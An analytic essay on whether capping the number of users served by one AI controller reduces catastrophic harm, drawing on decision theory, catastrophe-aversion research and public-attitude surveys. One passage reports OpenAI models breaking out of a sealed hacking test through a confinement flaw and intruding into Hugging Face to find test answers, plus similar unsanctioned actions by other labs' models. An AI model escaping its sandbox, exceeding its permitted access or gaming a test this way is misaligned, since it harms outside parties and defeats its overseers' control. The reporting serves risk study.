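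Insurers are discussing a remedy that resembles a cap. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has warned that flaws in a widely used model could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries, Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. According to The Royal Gazette, the broker advises reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to treat AI risks as perils that affect the whole market and to build aggregation limits, which restrict how much an insurer can lose to a single cause. These limits protect the insurer's capital but don't reduce the number of people who depend on the model.

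### The running example with convex harm

Nobody knows how fast the damage from an AI failure grows with its size. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing software subscriptions, explains that there is too little data on AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses cluster. Analysts have to use data from cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model releases instead.

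Without data, analysts can try out a formula. Rheinberger and Treich describe safety criteria that raise the number of deaths to a power, with an exponent above 1 for a catastrophe-averse regulator. They object that such criteria lack a good theoretical basis. The exponent of 1.2 used below is likewise an assumption, chosen to represent moderately convex harm.

Let a failure that harms n users do n¹·² units of damage, where one unit is the damage from harming one user alone. With a single controller, a failure does 1,000,000¹·², or 15.8 million, units of damage. A 1% chance of that gives an expected 158,500 units a year. For ten controllers:

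- If one fails, the damage is 100,000¹·², or 1 million units. The probability is 9.135%, which contributes 91,350 units.
- If two fail, the damage is 200,000¹·², or 2.3 million units. The probability is 0.415%, which contributes 9,540 units.
- Years with three or more failures contribute about 430 units.

The total is about 101,300 units, 36% less than with one controller, although the expected number of people harmed is still 10,000 a year. The total is lower because each victim of the million-user failure suffers 58% more than each victim of a 100,000-user failure. The calculation treats two failures in the same year as simultaneous. If they happened months apart, the reduction would be 37%.

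| Exponent | Damage per person in a million-user failure, compared with a 100,000-user failure | Effect of the cap on expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21% lower | 25% increase |
| 1.0 | the same | none |
| 1.1 | 26% higher | 20% reduction |
| 1.2 | 58% higher | 36% reduction |
| 1.5 | 3.2 times as high | 67% reduction |

Even mildly convex harm can reverse the argument for spending money on testing instead of a cap. Suppose total harm grows as the number of affected users raised to the power 1.2, so that each user loses $2,000 in a 100,000-user failure and about $3,170 in a million-user failure. Expected damage is then $31.7 million a year with one controller and $20.3 million with ten. The $2 million cap prevents $11.4 million of damage, while the same money spent on the testing described earlier would prevent $6.3 million. The cap is the better use of the money once each victim of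 the large failure loses about a quarter more than each victim of a small one.

### When small failures do more damage per person

Damage per person can also fall as failures get larger, because people notice a large failure sooner. Suppose one affected user in 1,000 complains each day and the operator steps in after 1,000 complaints. A failure that affects a million users would be stopped after one day, and one that affects 100,000 would be stopped after ten. Both cause a million user-days of harm, so dividing the users among ten systems would make failures about ten times as frequent without making each one less damaging. Expected harm would rise from 10,000 user-days a year to 100,000.

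The operator could avoid this by responding to the share of users who complain instead of the number. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a fault harms one user in 100,000, a controller with 100,000 users will produce one case on average, which could pass for bad luck, while a controller with a million will produce ten, enough to suggest a pattern. Operators who divide their users can still detect the pattern by pooling reports. Trout and colleagues and CSIS both recommend shared databases of AI incidents, mainly to help insurers set prices and improve safety.

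Other costs barely depend on a failure's size. If finding the cause of a failure costs $5 million, the expected cost of investigations rises from $50,000 a year with one controller to $500,000 with ten.

A smooth formula like n¹·² also leaves out thresholds, because some kinds of damage occur only when a failure passes a certain size. Suppose insurers would withdraw after any year with more than $500 million in losses, and a single controller has a 1% chance of causing that each year. Ten controllers would cause it only if at least three failed in the same year, which happens about once in 8,800 years. But if insurers would withdraw after losses of $100 million, one small failure would be enough, and the yearly chance of withdrawal would be 9.6% with ten controllers, compared with 1% with one. A cap therefore makes this kind of damage more likely if it is too loose to keep a single failure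 below the threshold.

### Small failures as signals

The psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no function of the number of deaths can represent an accident's impact on society, because the impact depends partly on whether people see the accident as a sign of future trouble. An accident that does little direct harm can have enormous consequences if it convinces people that worse ones are likely.

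A breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, fits this description. On 16 July 2026, the company disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days inside its systems. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the intruder was its AI. Its models had been taking a hacking test in a sealed environment, found a previously unknown flaw in the software that confined them, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. According to CSIS, they didn't touch customer data, so a formula based on the number of customers harmed would give a damage of zero.

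Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. A review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs recommended that they check whether their insurance would cover a rogue agent's actions. The alarm had some basis. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a similar test, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. But insurers had already begun to retreat from covering AI agents. On 10 July, the organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for such agents.

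The signal argument weakens the case for a cap when all ten controllers run the same model. A failure in one may reveal a flaw in the other nine, so users and regulators have reason to react as if all million users were in danger. Suppose lost trust costs the operator $50 million in any year with a failure, however many users the failure harms. The expected cost is then $500,000 a year with one controller and $4.8 million with ten. The difference would cancel more than a third of the $11.4 million the cap saved in the earlier calculation.

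But if the flaw is real, the alarm is useful. When one controller serves a million people, the operator may discover the flaw only after it has harmed all of them. With ten controllers, the first failure harms 100,000, and the operator has a chance to repair the other nine before they fail too. If only one controller has the flaw, shutting down the others for checks harms users for no benefit. Operators may have to decide whether to shut them down before knowing whether they share the flaw. After the Hugging Face disclosure, the public waited five days to learn whose models were responsible.

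## The case for caution about the worst outcomes themselves

If a failure does the same damage to each affected user however many are affected, the argument from convex harm does not support a cap. Some philosophers and economists think a planner could still reasonably prefer ten controllers to one, because she may care about the spread of outcomes as well as their average.

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, describes two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can explain these choices only by supposing that the second $50 is worth less than the first, which is true only of Alice. If harm is convex, a planner has Alice's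 kind of reason for a cap. A planner with Bob's kind of reason would want one even if harming a million people were exactly ten times as bad as harming 100,000.

Buchak thinks Bob is rational. Bob knows how much he values each outcome and how likely it is, but he still has to decide how willing he is to give up a guaranteed modest result for a chance of a better one. Expected utility theory settles that tradeoff the same way for everyone, by averaging.

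Her evidence includes a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities fits both choices. The first implies that 0.1 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0) is greater than 0.11 × u($1m), and the second implies that it is smaller. People who choose this way seem to value the guarantee itself.

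### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative adds a third ingredient, the person's attitude to risk, to utilities and probabilities. Order the possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility of an option is then

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, unlikely improvements count for less than their probability, and Buchak calls the person risk-avoidant. Her example is r(p) = p², which fits both of Allais's choices if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to the person as $1 million.

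In the running example, let utility be minus the number of users harmed. With one controller, the worst outcome is −1,000,000, and there is a 99% chance that no users are harmed, which is 1,000,000 better. The score is therefore −1,000,000 + 0.99² × 1,000,000, or −19,900.

With ten controllers, counting losses is easier. A loss with probability q gets the weight 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q².

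- The first 100,000 users come to harm if any controller fails. The probability is 9.562% and the weight 18.209%, which contributes 18,209 to the loss.
- The second 100,000 come to harm if at least two fail. The probability is 0.427% and the weight 0.851%, which contributes 851.
- Everything beyond that contributes about 23.

The score is about −19,080, only 4% better than with one controller. When q is small, q² is negligible and the weight is close to 2q, so this function roughly doubles the importance of every rare loss, whether it affects 100,000 people or a million. Ten controllers score slightly better only because their small failures are a little less rare.

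The function mainly gives extra weight to improvements near certainty. Stefánsson asks whether cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 1% to zero is worth no more than cutting it from 51% to 50%, as expected utility theory implies. With r(p) = p², it is worth about twice as much. But the cap moves the operator further from certainty by lowering the chance of a year without any failure from 99% to 90.4%.

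This planner would not pay for the cap. It would improve her score by 816 users, which at $2,000 per harmed user is worth $1.6 million, less than the $2 million the cap costs. Spending that money on testing that reduces the single controller's failure rate to 0.8% would improve her score by 3,964 users, worth $7.9 million. Risk aversion can therefore strengthen the case for testing more than the case for a cap. Using a different kind of welfare function, Rheinberger and Treich similarly find that a catastrophe-averse planner puts more effort than a utilitarian into reducing losses generally.

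The decision reverses if the planner instead gives 99% of the weight to expected harm and 1% to expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years. This weighting also fits Buchak's theory, with the risk function r(p) = 0.99p up to p = 0.99, followed by a line about twice as steep. One controller again scores −19,900, but ten score about −11,340, which is 43% better. The planner now values the cap at $17 million and the testing at only $8 million.

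The single controller worries both planners equally, and both satisfy Buchak's conditions. So a defender of caps must show that the extreme end of the distribution deserves special weight. That is a stronger claim than saying risk aversion can be rational. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) derives one two-part rule of this general kind from axioms that require a decision-maker to be sensitive to both rare and common events. The rule combines an expected-utility term with a term for avoiding catastrophe.

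It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. Buchak's theory is about how one person pursues her own ends. A risk-avoidant user gives both arrangements the same score, because the cap changes the spread of the total but not her own risk. A planner who buys the cap to reduce that spread therefore overrides the users' unanimous preference to save $2.

### Worst cases, thresholds and unknown probabilities

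Other cautious rules give conflicting advice about the same two arrangements.

| What the planner compares | One controller | Ten controllers | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of years | 1,000,000 users | about 144,000 users | Ten |
| Worst possible harm (minimax) | 1,000,000 users | 1,000,000 users | Neither |
| Highest expected harm if the failure rate is between 0.1% and 5% (maxmin expected utility) | 50,000 users | 50,000 users | Neither |
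| Chance of harming more than 500,000 users | 1% | about 2 in 10 billion | Ten |
| Chance of harming more than 50,000 users | 1% | 9.6% | One |

Under minimax, any cost breaks the tie against the cap, because the worst outcome with the cap is then a million people harmed and $2 million spent. Philosophers often call this rule maximin when they count utility instead of harm. Sunstein argues in *Averting Catastrophe* that governments may need maximin when they can't assign probabilities and the worst case is dire enough. A regulator who followed that advice would have to reduce the total number of people exposed to AI failures instead of dividing them among more controllers.

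Maxmin expected utility ranks the two arrangements equally only if they have the same range of possible failure rates. If the ten controllers had less testing and might fail as often as 6% of the time, their highest expected harm would be 60,000 users harmed, and the planner would choose the single controller.

She may also be unsure whether the ten fail independently, which doesn't affect expected harm but can eliminate the cap's advantage in expected shortfall. If she thinks the ten might always fail together, the worst case for expected shortfall is 1,000,000 users under either arrangement. Someone who is cautious about both large losses and unknown probabilities may therefore see no benefit in the cap. Stefánsson describes a milder version of maxmin that takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Applied to expected shortfall with equal weights, it gives about 572,000 users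 for the ten, so the ten are still the better choice under that rule.

Under a threshold rule, the planner minimises the chance of harm above a chosen level. The cap does better at thresholds from 100,000 users up to just below a million. It does worse below 100,000, because a single small failure then exceeds the threshold. A tighter cap can solve that problem. With a hundred controllers serving 10,000 users each, the chance of harming more than 50,000 users in a year is about 0.05%. A planner who knows her threshold can therefore work out how tight the cap must be.

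But she also has to decide which harms to add together. The philosopher Martin Peterson defines an outcome as catastrophic if its utility falls below some threshold, and Stefánsson raises this problem for that definition. If a higher speed limit causes 155 extra road deaths over four months, a government could count them as one outcome of its decision or as many separate ones. A planner could likewise count the failures of two controllers six months apart as one outcome or two. With one user per controller, about 10,000 people come to harm every year, each in a separate incident. If the planner's threshold is 5,000 people, she sees a catastrophe every year if she adds up the year's incidents and none if she counts each one separately.

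### A welfare function that penalises shared fates

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, leave the planner's probabilities alone and change how she combines people's well-being. They follow Harsanyi in most respects, but require her to respect everyone's preferences only when people's risks are independent. When many people's fates depend on one event, she may overrule them. They add that her choices shouldn't depend on how well off people already dead were, and that she should treat all generations alike. Her utility must then be either the usual sum or

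U = (1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂) … (1 − εuₙ)],

where uᵢ is the well-being of person i and ε is a number, other than zero, for which every εuᵢ is below 1. As ε approaches zero, the formula turns into the sum. A positive ε makes the planner catastrophe averse and a negative one makes her catastrophe accepting.

Rheinberger and Treich apply the formula to their two-person coin toss. The expected score is 1 − ε/2 if the coin decides whether both live or both die, and 1 if exactly one of them dies. A planner with a positive ε therefore prefers the arrangement in which exactly one dies.

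If each unharmed user in the running example has a well-being of 1, each harmed user has 0, and ε is one millionth, then harming a million users is 16.3 times as bad as harming 100,000. Compared with a year without failures, the expected loss is about 6,320 units with one controller and 3,890 with ten, so the cap reduces it by 39%. That is close to the 36% reduction from moderately convex harm. Here, though, each harmed user is no worse off in the larger failure than in the smaller one, and the extra badness comes entirely from the planner's judgement about people being harmed together.

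The result depends heavily on ε. If ε were 0.01, a failure that harmed 900,000 of the million users would hardly lower U, because the remaining 100,000 would keep it near its maximum. Only failures that harmed almost everyone would lower U much. A planner would need to choose ε to suit the size of the population, and the axioms provide no method for doing so.

Bommier and Zuber designed the function for the risk that the world ends. They quote the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who thought that spreading social risks would be especially "appealing if the fate of the human race were at stake". His argument is a much weaker reason to overrule a million people about a chatbot, unless its failure could endanger society as a whole. Bommier and Zuber take no side on whether ε should be positive, but they acknowledge the uncomfortable implication that, if it is, the planner would rather sacrifice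 the last generation for certain than give the last two generations an even chance of existing.

She would also have to discount the future. If the world has a probability p of ending in each period, her discount rate is p + (1 − p)εu. With p at 0.1% and εu at 2%, she would discount at about 2.1% a period, even though she treats all generations alike. Anyone who adopts the function to justify a cap has to accept such consequences in other areas or explain why the function applies only to AI.

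One can also object that the function isn't separable. In the example with ε at one millionth, protecting one user is worth 2.7 times as much if everyone else is harmed as if nobody else is.

The problem is limited because the formula multiplies users' terms together. If the other users' outcomes are fixed, their terms multiply every option's value by the same constant, so they can't change the ranking of options that affect only one controller's users. The same is true if the other users face independent risks. The planner needs to know about the others when their failures coincide with this controller's, or when she weighs protection against money counted outside the formula.

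### Charges of inconsistency

The strongest formal objections concern rules that treat catastrophes as a special category. Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, set out several requirements that a catastrophe-averse decision rule should meet and proved that no rule can meet them all. He concluded that planners should give up "rigid" rules such as maximin, though he left room for a less rigid aversion. Stefánsson notes that catastrophe aversion in Peterson's sense violates principles strictly weaker than those of expected utility theory. Rejecting expected utility theory is therefore not enough to defend such rules.

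A rule that allowed no trade-offs would forbid even a tiny increase in catastrophic risk, whatever the benefit. Its defenders can avoid this by ignoring either small differences in catastrophic risk or risks below some level. Stefánsson (2018) proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that, given some technical conditions, each solution breaks a plausible requirement.

Ignoring small differences can make preferences circular. Suppose a regulator chooses the cheaper of two designs when their chances of a million-user failure differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the safer one otherwise. Design A has a 0.80% chance of such a failure, B has 0.87% and C has 0.94%, and each is cheaper than the one before. She prefers B to A and C to B, but she also prefers A to C because their chances differ by 0.14 percentage points.

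Ignoring risks below a certain level avoids the circle but makes her separate decisions conflict with the one she would make about them all together. Suppose she disregards any yearly chance of catastrophe below 0.5% and must choose between a cheap and a cautious version of each of ten unrelated products. Each cheap version has a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, so she picks the cheap one every time. Together, the ten cheap versions have a 3.9% chance of causing at least one catastrophe, so she would prefer the cautious versions if she compared the two sets as packages. To be sure of avoiding this conflict, she would have to evaluate every policy she will ever consider at once, and Stefánsson points out that this isn't feasible.

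In reply, Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* disputes three premises of a similar theorem that Peterson published in 2006. Stefánsson built his own proof partly to avoid such objections. Others accept the proofs but reject one of the requirements. According to Stefánsson, the philosopher Daniel Steel, who defends the precautionary principle, thinks the results show which parts of standard decision theory its supporters must give up.

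The circle can't arise for planners who use risk-weighted expected utility, expected shortfall, or Bommier and Zuber's function, because each gives every option a single score. But Buchak's theory has a problem with decisions that unfold over time. Suppose a fault will harm 100,000 users unless a new repair tool works. The tool has an 11% chance of suiting the fault. If it does, using it has a 10 in 11 chance of saving everyone and a 1 in 11 chance of harming another 100,000. These are the probabilities in Allais's second choice.

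A planner with r(p) = p² must decide today whether to allow the tool. If she bans it, her score is −100,000. If she allows it, there is an 89% chance that 100,000 people will be harmed, a 10% chance that nobody will and a 1% chance that 200,000 will, which scores −100,990, so she bans it. But if she then learns that the tool suits the fault, using it scores about −34,700, and she wants to lift the ban. She could pay once to lock the tool away and again to get it back. Someone who counted only expected harm would allow it from the start.

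Critics say such preferences expose people to sure losses or lead them to pass up sure gains, but Buchak argues that none of these arguments shows that only maximisers of expected utility are rational. A planner who foresees her change of mind can at least avoid paying twice, either by making the ban permanent or by accepting from the start that she will use the tool. A permanent ban, however, also applies when the tool would save 100,000 people. Bommier and Zuber's planner avoids the problem because she maximises expected utility and departs from Harsanyi only in overruling people who share a risk.

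### When equal expected harm is itself a guess

All these calculations assume the operator knows the failure rate is 1%. Stefánsson distinguishes risks with known probabilities, such as an asteroid strike, from risks where people can at most judge which outcome is more likely. He puts human extinction caused by AI in another group, where people can't make even that comparison and experts admit their figures are guesses. Less extreme AI failures may leave some evidence, but an operator who has never run ten smaller controllers can't know that each would fail exactly as often as a single large one.

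How much this matters depends on the decision rule. Leaving the $2 million aside, the planner with r(p) = p² prefers the cap only while each small controller's failure rate stays below about 1.04%, which no operator could tell apart from 1%. The planner who gives 1% of the weight to expected shortfall would accept the cap until the rate reached about 1.8%, when expected harm would be 80% higher than with one controller. A planner who is strongly concerned about the extreme end of the distribution can therefore still have reason to prefer the cap when the failure rate is poorly estimated, provided that the controllers fail independently.

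Operators can test only for faults they have thought of, whereas a limit on reach can contain a fault nobody imagined, if the fault doesn't spread between controllers. This is probably the best reason to give a cap some credit beyond its calculated effect. But dividing control can also cause failures nobody foresaw. Stefánsson makes the same point about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which might make a climate catastrophe less likely but an unforeseen disaster more likely. He sees no consensus on how to choose rationally when people suspect they have overlooked a possible outcome.

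A cautious rule is also no easier to defend when the probabilities are unknown. Stewart (2025), in *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability general cautions about precaution*, extends Peterson's impossibility results to such cases.

Stefánsson suggests that a planner who lacks good probabilities could wait for more evidence, or choose an option she can change later. Running several controllers may help with both. Suppose the true annual failure rate is 5% instead of 1%. A single controller would still have a 60% chance of getting through ten years without failing, so a clean record would be weak evidence that it is safe. Ten independent controllers would have only a 0.6% chance of all getting through ten years without failing. If they did, the operator could be fairly confident that the rate was below 5% and could consider merging some of them. However, the record would also be clean if all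 ten shared a fault that had not yet been triggered.

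## Fairness and public attitudes to one large failure or many small ones

Some people would choose the single controller even if the cap had no other drawbacks, because everyone suffers alike when the single controller fails. Under the cap, a typical failure harms 100,000 users and spares the other 900,000. Schelling's family had a similar reason for flying together, and Schelling thought society should permit and even encourage this. Rheinberger and Treich say that planners who reason this way have common-fate preferences.

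### When sharing a fate is better

Stefánsson uses his example of two village doctors, Ann and Bob, to show how this preference can conflict with other people's interests. Someone who cares about equal outcomes might prefer a 50% chance that both die to the certainty that exactly one will, because the two would then share the same fate. The villagers would rather lose exactly one doctor.

Fleurbaey's method, which averages square roots and squares the result, can be used to measure the preference. If life counts as 1 and death as 0, the death of exactly one of the two doctors scores 0.25, and a 50% chance that both die scores 0.5. The planner would be indifferent only if the chance that both die rose to 75%, or 1.5 expected deaths instead of one. Rheinberger and Treich attribute this result to the squaring, because a function that curves upwards at that step makes the planner catastrophe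 accepting.

The argument is much weaker for most AI systems, because their users are only part of society. In the running example, Fleurbaey's method made the expected loss 89% larger with ten controllers than with one, but that calculation treated the million users as the whole society. If they instead belong to a society of 100 million, even a failure that hits every user leaves 99 million people unharmed, and the method rates ten controllers less than 0.5% worse than one. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are about a seventh of humanity, so even a failure that hit all of them would spare most people.

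Users who compete with each other may have a better reason to prefer one controller. If ten shops use AI agents to take orders and one agent fails, that shop loses customers to the other nine. If all ten agents fail on the same day, most customers may come back the next. Each shop then loses less than if it had failed alone, so harm grows more slowly than the number of shops affected.

### Equal risks and larger catastrophes

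Equality can also apply to people's risks before anyone knows the outcome. Keeney proved in 1980 that if these risks are independent, making them more equal without changing the expected number of deaths always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic.

Making two people's independent risks of death more equal raises the chance that both die, even if the expected number of deaths stays the same. Suppose the first person has a probability p₁ of dying and the second a smaller probability p₂, and a policy moves an amount of risk δ from the first to the second, where δ is at most half the gap between p₁ and p₂. The chance that both die rises from p₁p₂ to (p₁ − δ)(p₂ + δ). Because the expected number of deaths is unchanged, the chance that neither dies rises by the same amount. For instance, the chance that both die is 0.0075% when their risks are 1.5% and 0.5%, and 0.01% when each has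 a 1% risk. Stefánsson gives an extreme case in which Ann and Bob are a village's two doctors, and Ann is certain to die unless they each take an independent 50% risk. Sharing the risk equally raises the chance that the village loses both doctors from zero to 25%.

In real disasters, people's risks are rarely independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends the theorem to risks that depend on each other. Its example has two people and eight equally likely states of the world. At first the risks are independent, and one person dies in four states and the other in two. A policy then equalises the risks, so that each dies in three. The policy's effect on the chance that both die depends on how many of those states overlap.

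| Arrangement | Correlation | Both die | Exactly one dies | Neither dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal risks, independent | 0 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| Equal risks, one state in common | −0.07 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 |
| Equal risks, no state in common | −0.6 | 0 | 6/8 | 2/8 |
| Equal risks, all three states in common | 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 5/8 |

The expected number of deaths is 0.75 throughout. Equalising the risks makes the distribution more catastrophic only if the correlation between people's fates afterwards is above a threshold, which is −0.07 in this example. Bernard and colleagues prove that the correlation is above the threshold whenever the policy raises the correlation or leaves it unchanged. A planner who wants to equalise the risks without making the distribution more catastrophic therefore has to lower the correlation.

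In groups of more than two people, the correlation between each pair's risks doesn't determine how likely everyone is to die. In one of the paper's examples, no two of three people's risks are correlated, either before or after a transfer. The transfer raises the variance of the death toll but lowers the chance that all three die from one in eight to zero.

Some technologies equalise people's risks but also make people more likely to be harmed together. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better car navigation system, which could narrow the gap between good and bad drivers but might also have a bug that makes it fail in every car on the same day. An AI model that gives everyone advice of the same quality could have both effects.

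A pure cap avoids Keeney's conflict because it changes only the correlation between users' risks. The planner can therefore reduce the spread of outcomes without making users' chances less equal, provided the ten controllers are equally good.

### Controllers of unequal quality

Suppose instead that five of the controllers each have a 0.5% yearly chance of failing and the other five each have a 1.5% chance. Expected harm is still 10,000 users a year, but half the users now face three times the risk of the other half. The chance that two or more controllers fail in the same year drops from 0.427% to 0.416%. Keeney's theorem implies some reduction, but this one is far too small to justify the inequality.

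*Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* argues that if two policies lead to the same expected number of cancer cases, there is a reason to favour the one that spreads the risk more evenly. By that standard, controllers with unequal failure rates give users a complaint that they wouldn't have against a single controller with a 1% failure rate. The ex ante prioritarian planner, who was neutral between a single controller and several equally reliable ones, would prefer the single controller in this case.

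An operator could address the complaint by rotating users, so that each spends half the year on a better controller and half on a worse one. Everyone's yearly risk would return to about 1%, and a single failure would still harm only 100,000 people. But rotation is difficult if an agent needs months of a user's history to work well. Operators may also want to reserve the better controllers for customers who pay more.

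Research on automated hiring and lending raises a fairness objection to the single controller. Suppose three employers each reject half of all applicants. If they share a model and apply the same standard, all three reject the same half of applicants, whereas if their decisions are independent, only one applicant in eight is rejected by all three. The average applicant receives 1.5 rejections either way, but a shared model concentrates them on the same people. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes the same worry about banks and notes that it can arise even when different models share only some components.

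Sharing a hiring algorithm may have little effect in practice on how many people are rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined models supplied by the assessment company pymetrics and found 42 that served more than one employer. Very few people had applied to two employers that used the same model. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it likelier that some people face rejection everywhere. They also point out that a single system can combine many algorithms and perform at least as well as those algorithms do separately. A cap on users wouldn't necessarily prevent repeated rejection by the same controller, because the employers an applicant chooses could still all use that controller.

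### What people choose in surveys

When researchers ask people directly, most express catastrophe acceptance, although the nuclear engineers of the 1970s assumed the public was catastrophe averse. Of the 19 survey results Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

In 1995 Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% chose to reduce large accidents. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing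 the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%.

Rheinberger estimated how strong this preference is by having people choose between road-safety policies with different accident frequencies and death tolls. Their choices implied that harm grows as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84. In the running example, each victim of a million-user failure would then count 31% less than each victim of a 100,000-user failure, and ten controllers would be about 43% worse than one. But the policies in the survey involved between one and six deaths a year, so applying the exponent to a million users extrapolates far beyond the data.

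Views about blame may explain some of these answers. In a debriefing, Rheinberger's participants said that a planner should be held responsible for a series of small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. An operator that sent one faulty update to a million people would find it harder to blame chance.

The most lopsided result is weaker evidence against a cap than it looks. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease and a limited supply of serum. Giving everyone a low dose would leave each islander with a 10% risk of dying. Giving the 50 northerners a double dose would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. The expected death toll is ten either way, and 52 of 53 participants chose equal doses. Equal doses are the more catastrophic option, as Keeney's theorem implies, but the variance of the death toll is only 3% higher. Participants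 probably chose them for fairness, since they almost always called their preferred option the fairer one. *Is human life worth peanuts?* also suggests that people may gamble with lives because they want everyone to have the same chance. This result is therefore better evidence against unequal controllers than against a cap.

Another of Keller and Sarin's questions separates the two motives, because every person at risk has the same chance of survival under both options. Rescuers can try to reach miners in two separate mines, with a 50% chance of losing them all, or save the miners in one mine chosen at random. *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health* (Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen, 2023) reports that most participants chose the first option, in which all the miners live or die together. By contrast, the same paper cites a survey of a representative Spanish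 sample in which respondents, when asked about health, disliked uncertainty about the total more than they disliked unequal outcomes.

Three of the studies listed by Rheinberger and Treich found catastrophe aversion. Hammerton and colleagues asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one unnamed person to save 99 others or let each of the 100 face an independent 1% risk of death. 100 of the 118 respondents approved of the sacrifice, which avoids a 26% chance of two or more deaths. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks.

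Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French administrators to compare accidents killing 100 or 1,000 people with a one in ten chance of an accident killing ten. Their answers showed strong catastrophe aversion, but they were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. Itaoka and colleagues studied what people would pay to reduce the risks of fossil-fuel and nuclear power. Respondents focused on how many people a nuclear accident might kill and gave little attention to its probability.

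Rheinberger and Treich suggest that dread and a lack of control explain why people were averse to nuclear catastrophes but accepted large road accidents. AI failures share features with both. Users have little control over a fault in a model, but most of them probably don't dread a wrong answer from a chatbot as they would a reactor accident.

### How far to trust the answers

All these life-and-death choices are hypothetical, most involve fewer than 1,000 people, and researchers typically ask participants to ignore the costs. The wording can also change which option most people choose. In a well-known problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and officials can either accept 400 certain deaths or take a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that everyone does. The gamble was chosen by 78% of people when the options were described in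 terms of deaths, but only 28% when they were described in terms of lives saved. When Druckman later gave people both descriptions at once, 43% chose the certain outcome. An operator could therefore get the answer it wanted by choosing whether to ask users about people harmed or people protected.

More recent experiments don't show a clear majority for either side. Attema and colleagues asked 146 students and recent graduates to choose between two coin tosses that would decide how long two groups of people lived. In the first, both groups lived for 30 years or both lived for 40. In the second, the coin decided which group lived for 30 years and which for 40. Participants chose the second toss 52.7% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Most participants leaned clearly one way or the other, so indifference doesn't explain the result. They agreed much more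 that both groups should have a chance at the longer life, with 84% opposed to giving it to one group without a toss.

In Manghi and Di Cagno's *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (2026), each of 91 participants had €20 of real money and a 5% chance of losing it all. They would pay an average of €2.21 to remove the risk if everyone had a separate draw, but €1.92 if one draw decided the result for the whole room. Sharing the risk lowered what they would pay by 13%, although their own chance of losing was the same. If AI users behave similarly, they will pay less for protection against a failure of the single controller than against a failure of one of ten. But the participants were mostly students at one Italian university, and they were protecting their own money rather than choosing for others.

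The closest evidence about AI comes from research on self-driving cars. Huang (2020) reports an earlier study in which people weighted deaths from software bugs in automated vehicles about four times as heavily as deaths from conventional vehicles, and deaths from hacking 5.5 times as heavily. These results are about the cause of a death and don't show whether people mind more when many die together. Multiplying all AI-related harm by four would strengthen the case for better testing but wouldn't change which of two arrangements with equal expected harm people prefer.

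People react differently to real disasters. Zeckhauser notes in *The Economics of Catastrophes* (1996) that Americans saw a 1994 air crash that killed 130 people as a catastrophe, but not the 1,000 or so road deaths in the same week. He calls this the "catastrophe mentality" and thinks it leads people to give concentrated losses too much weight. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant released too little radiation to cause even one expected case of cancer, yet it helped halt the building of American nuclear plants for decades. As discussed earlier, people may be reacting partly to what an accident signals about future ones.

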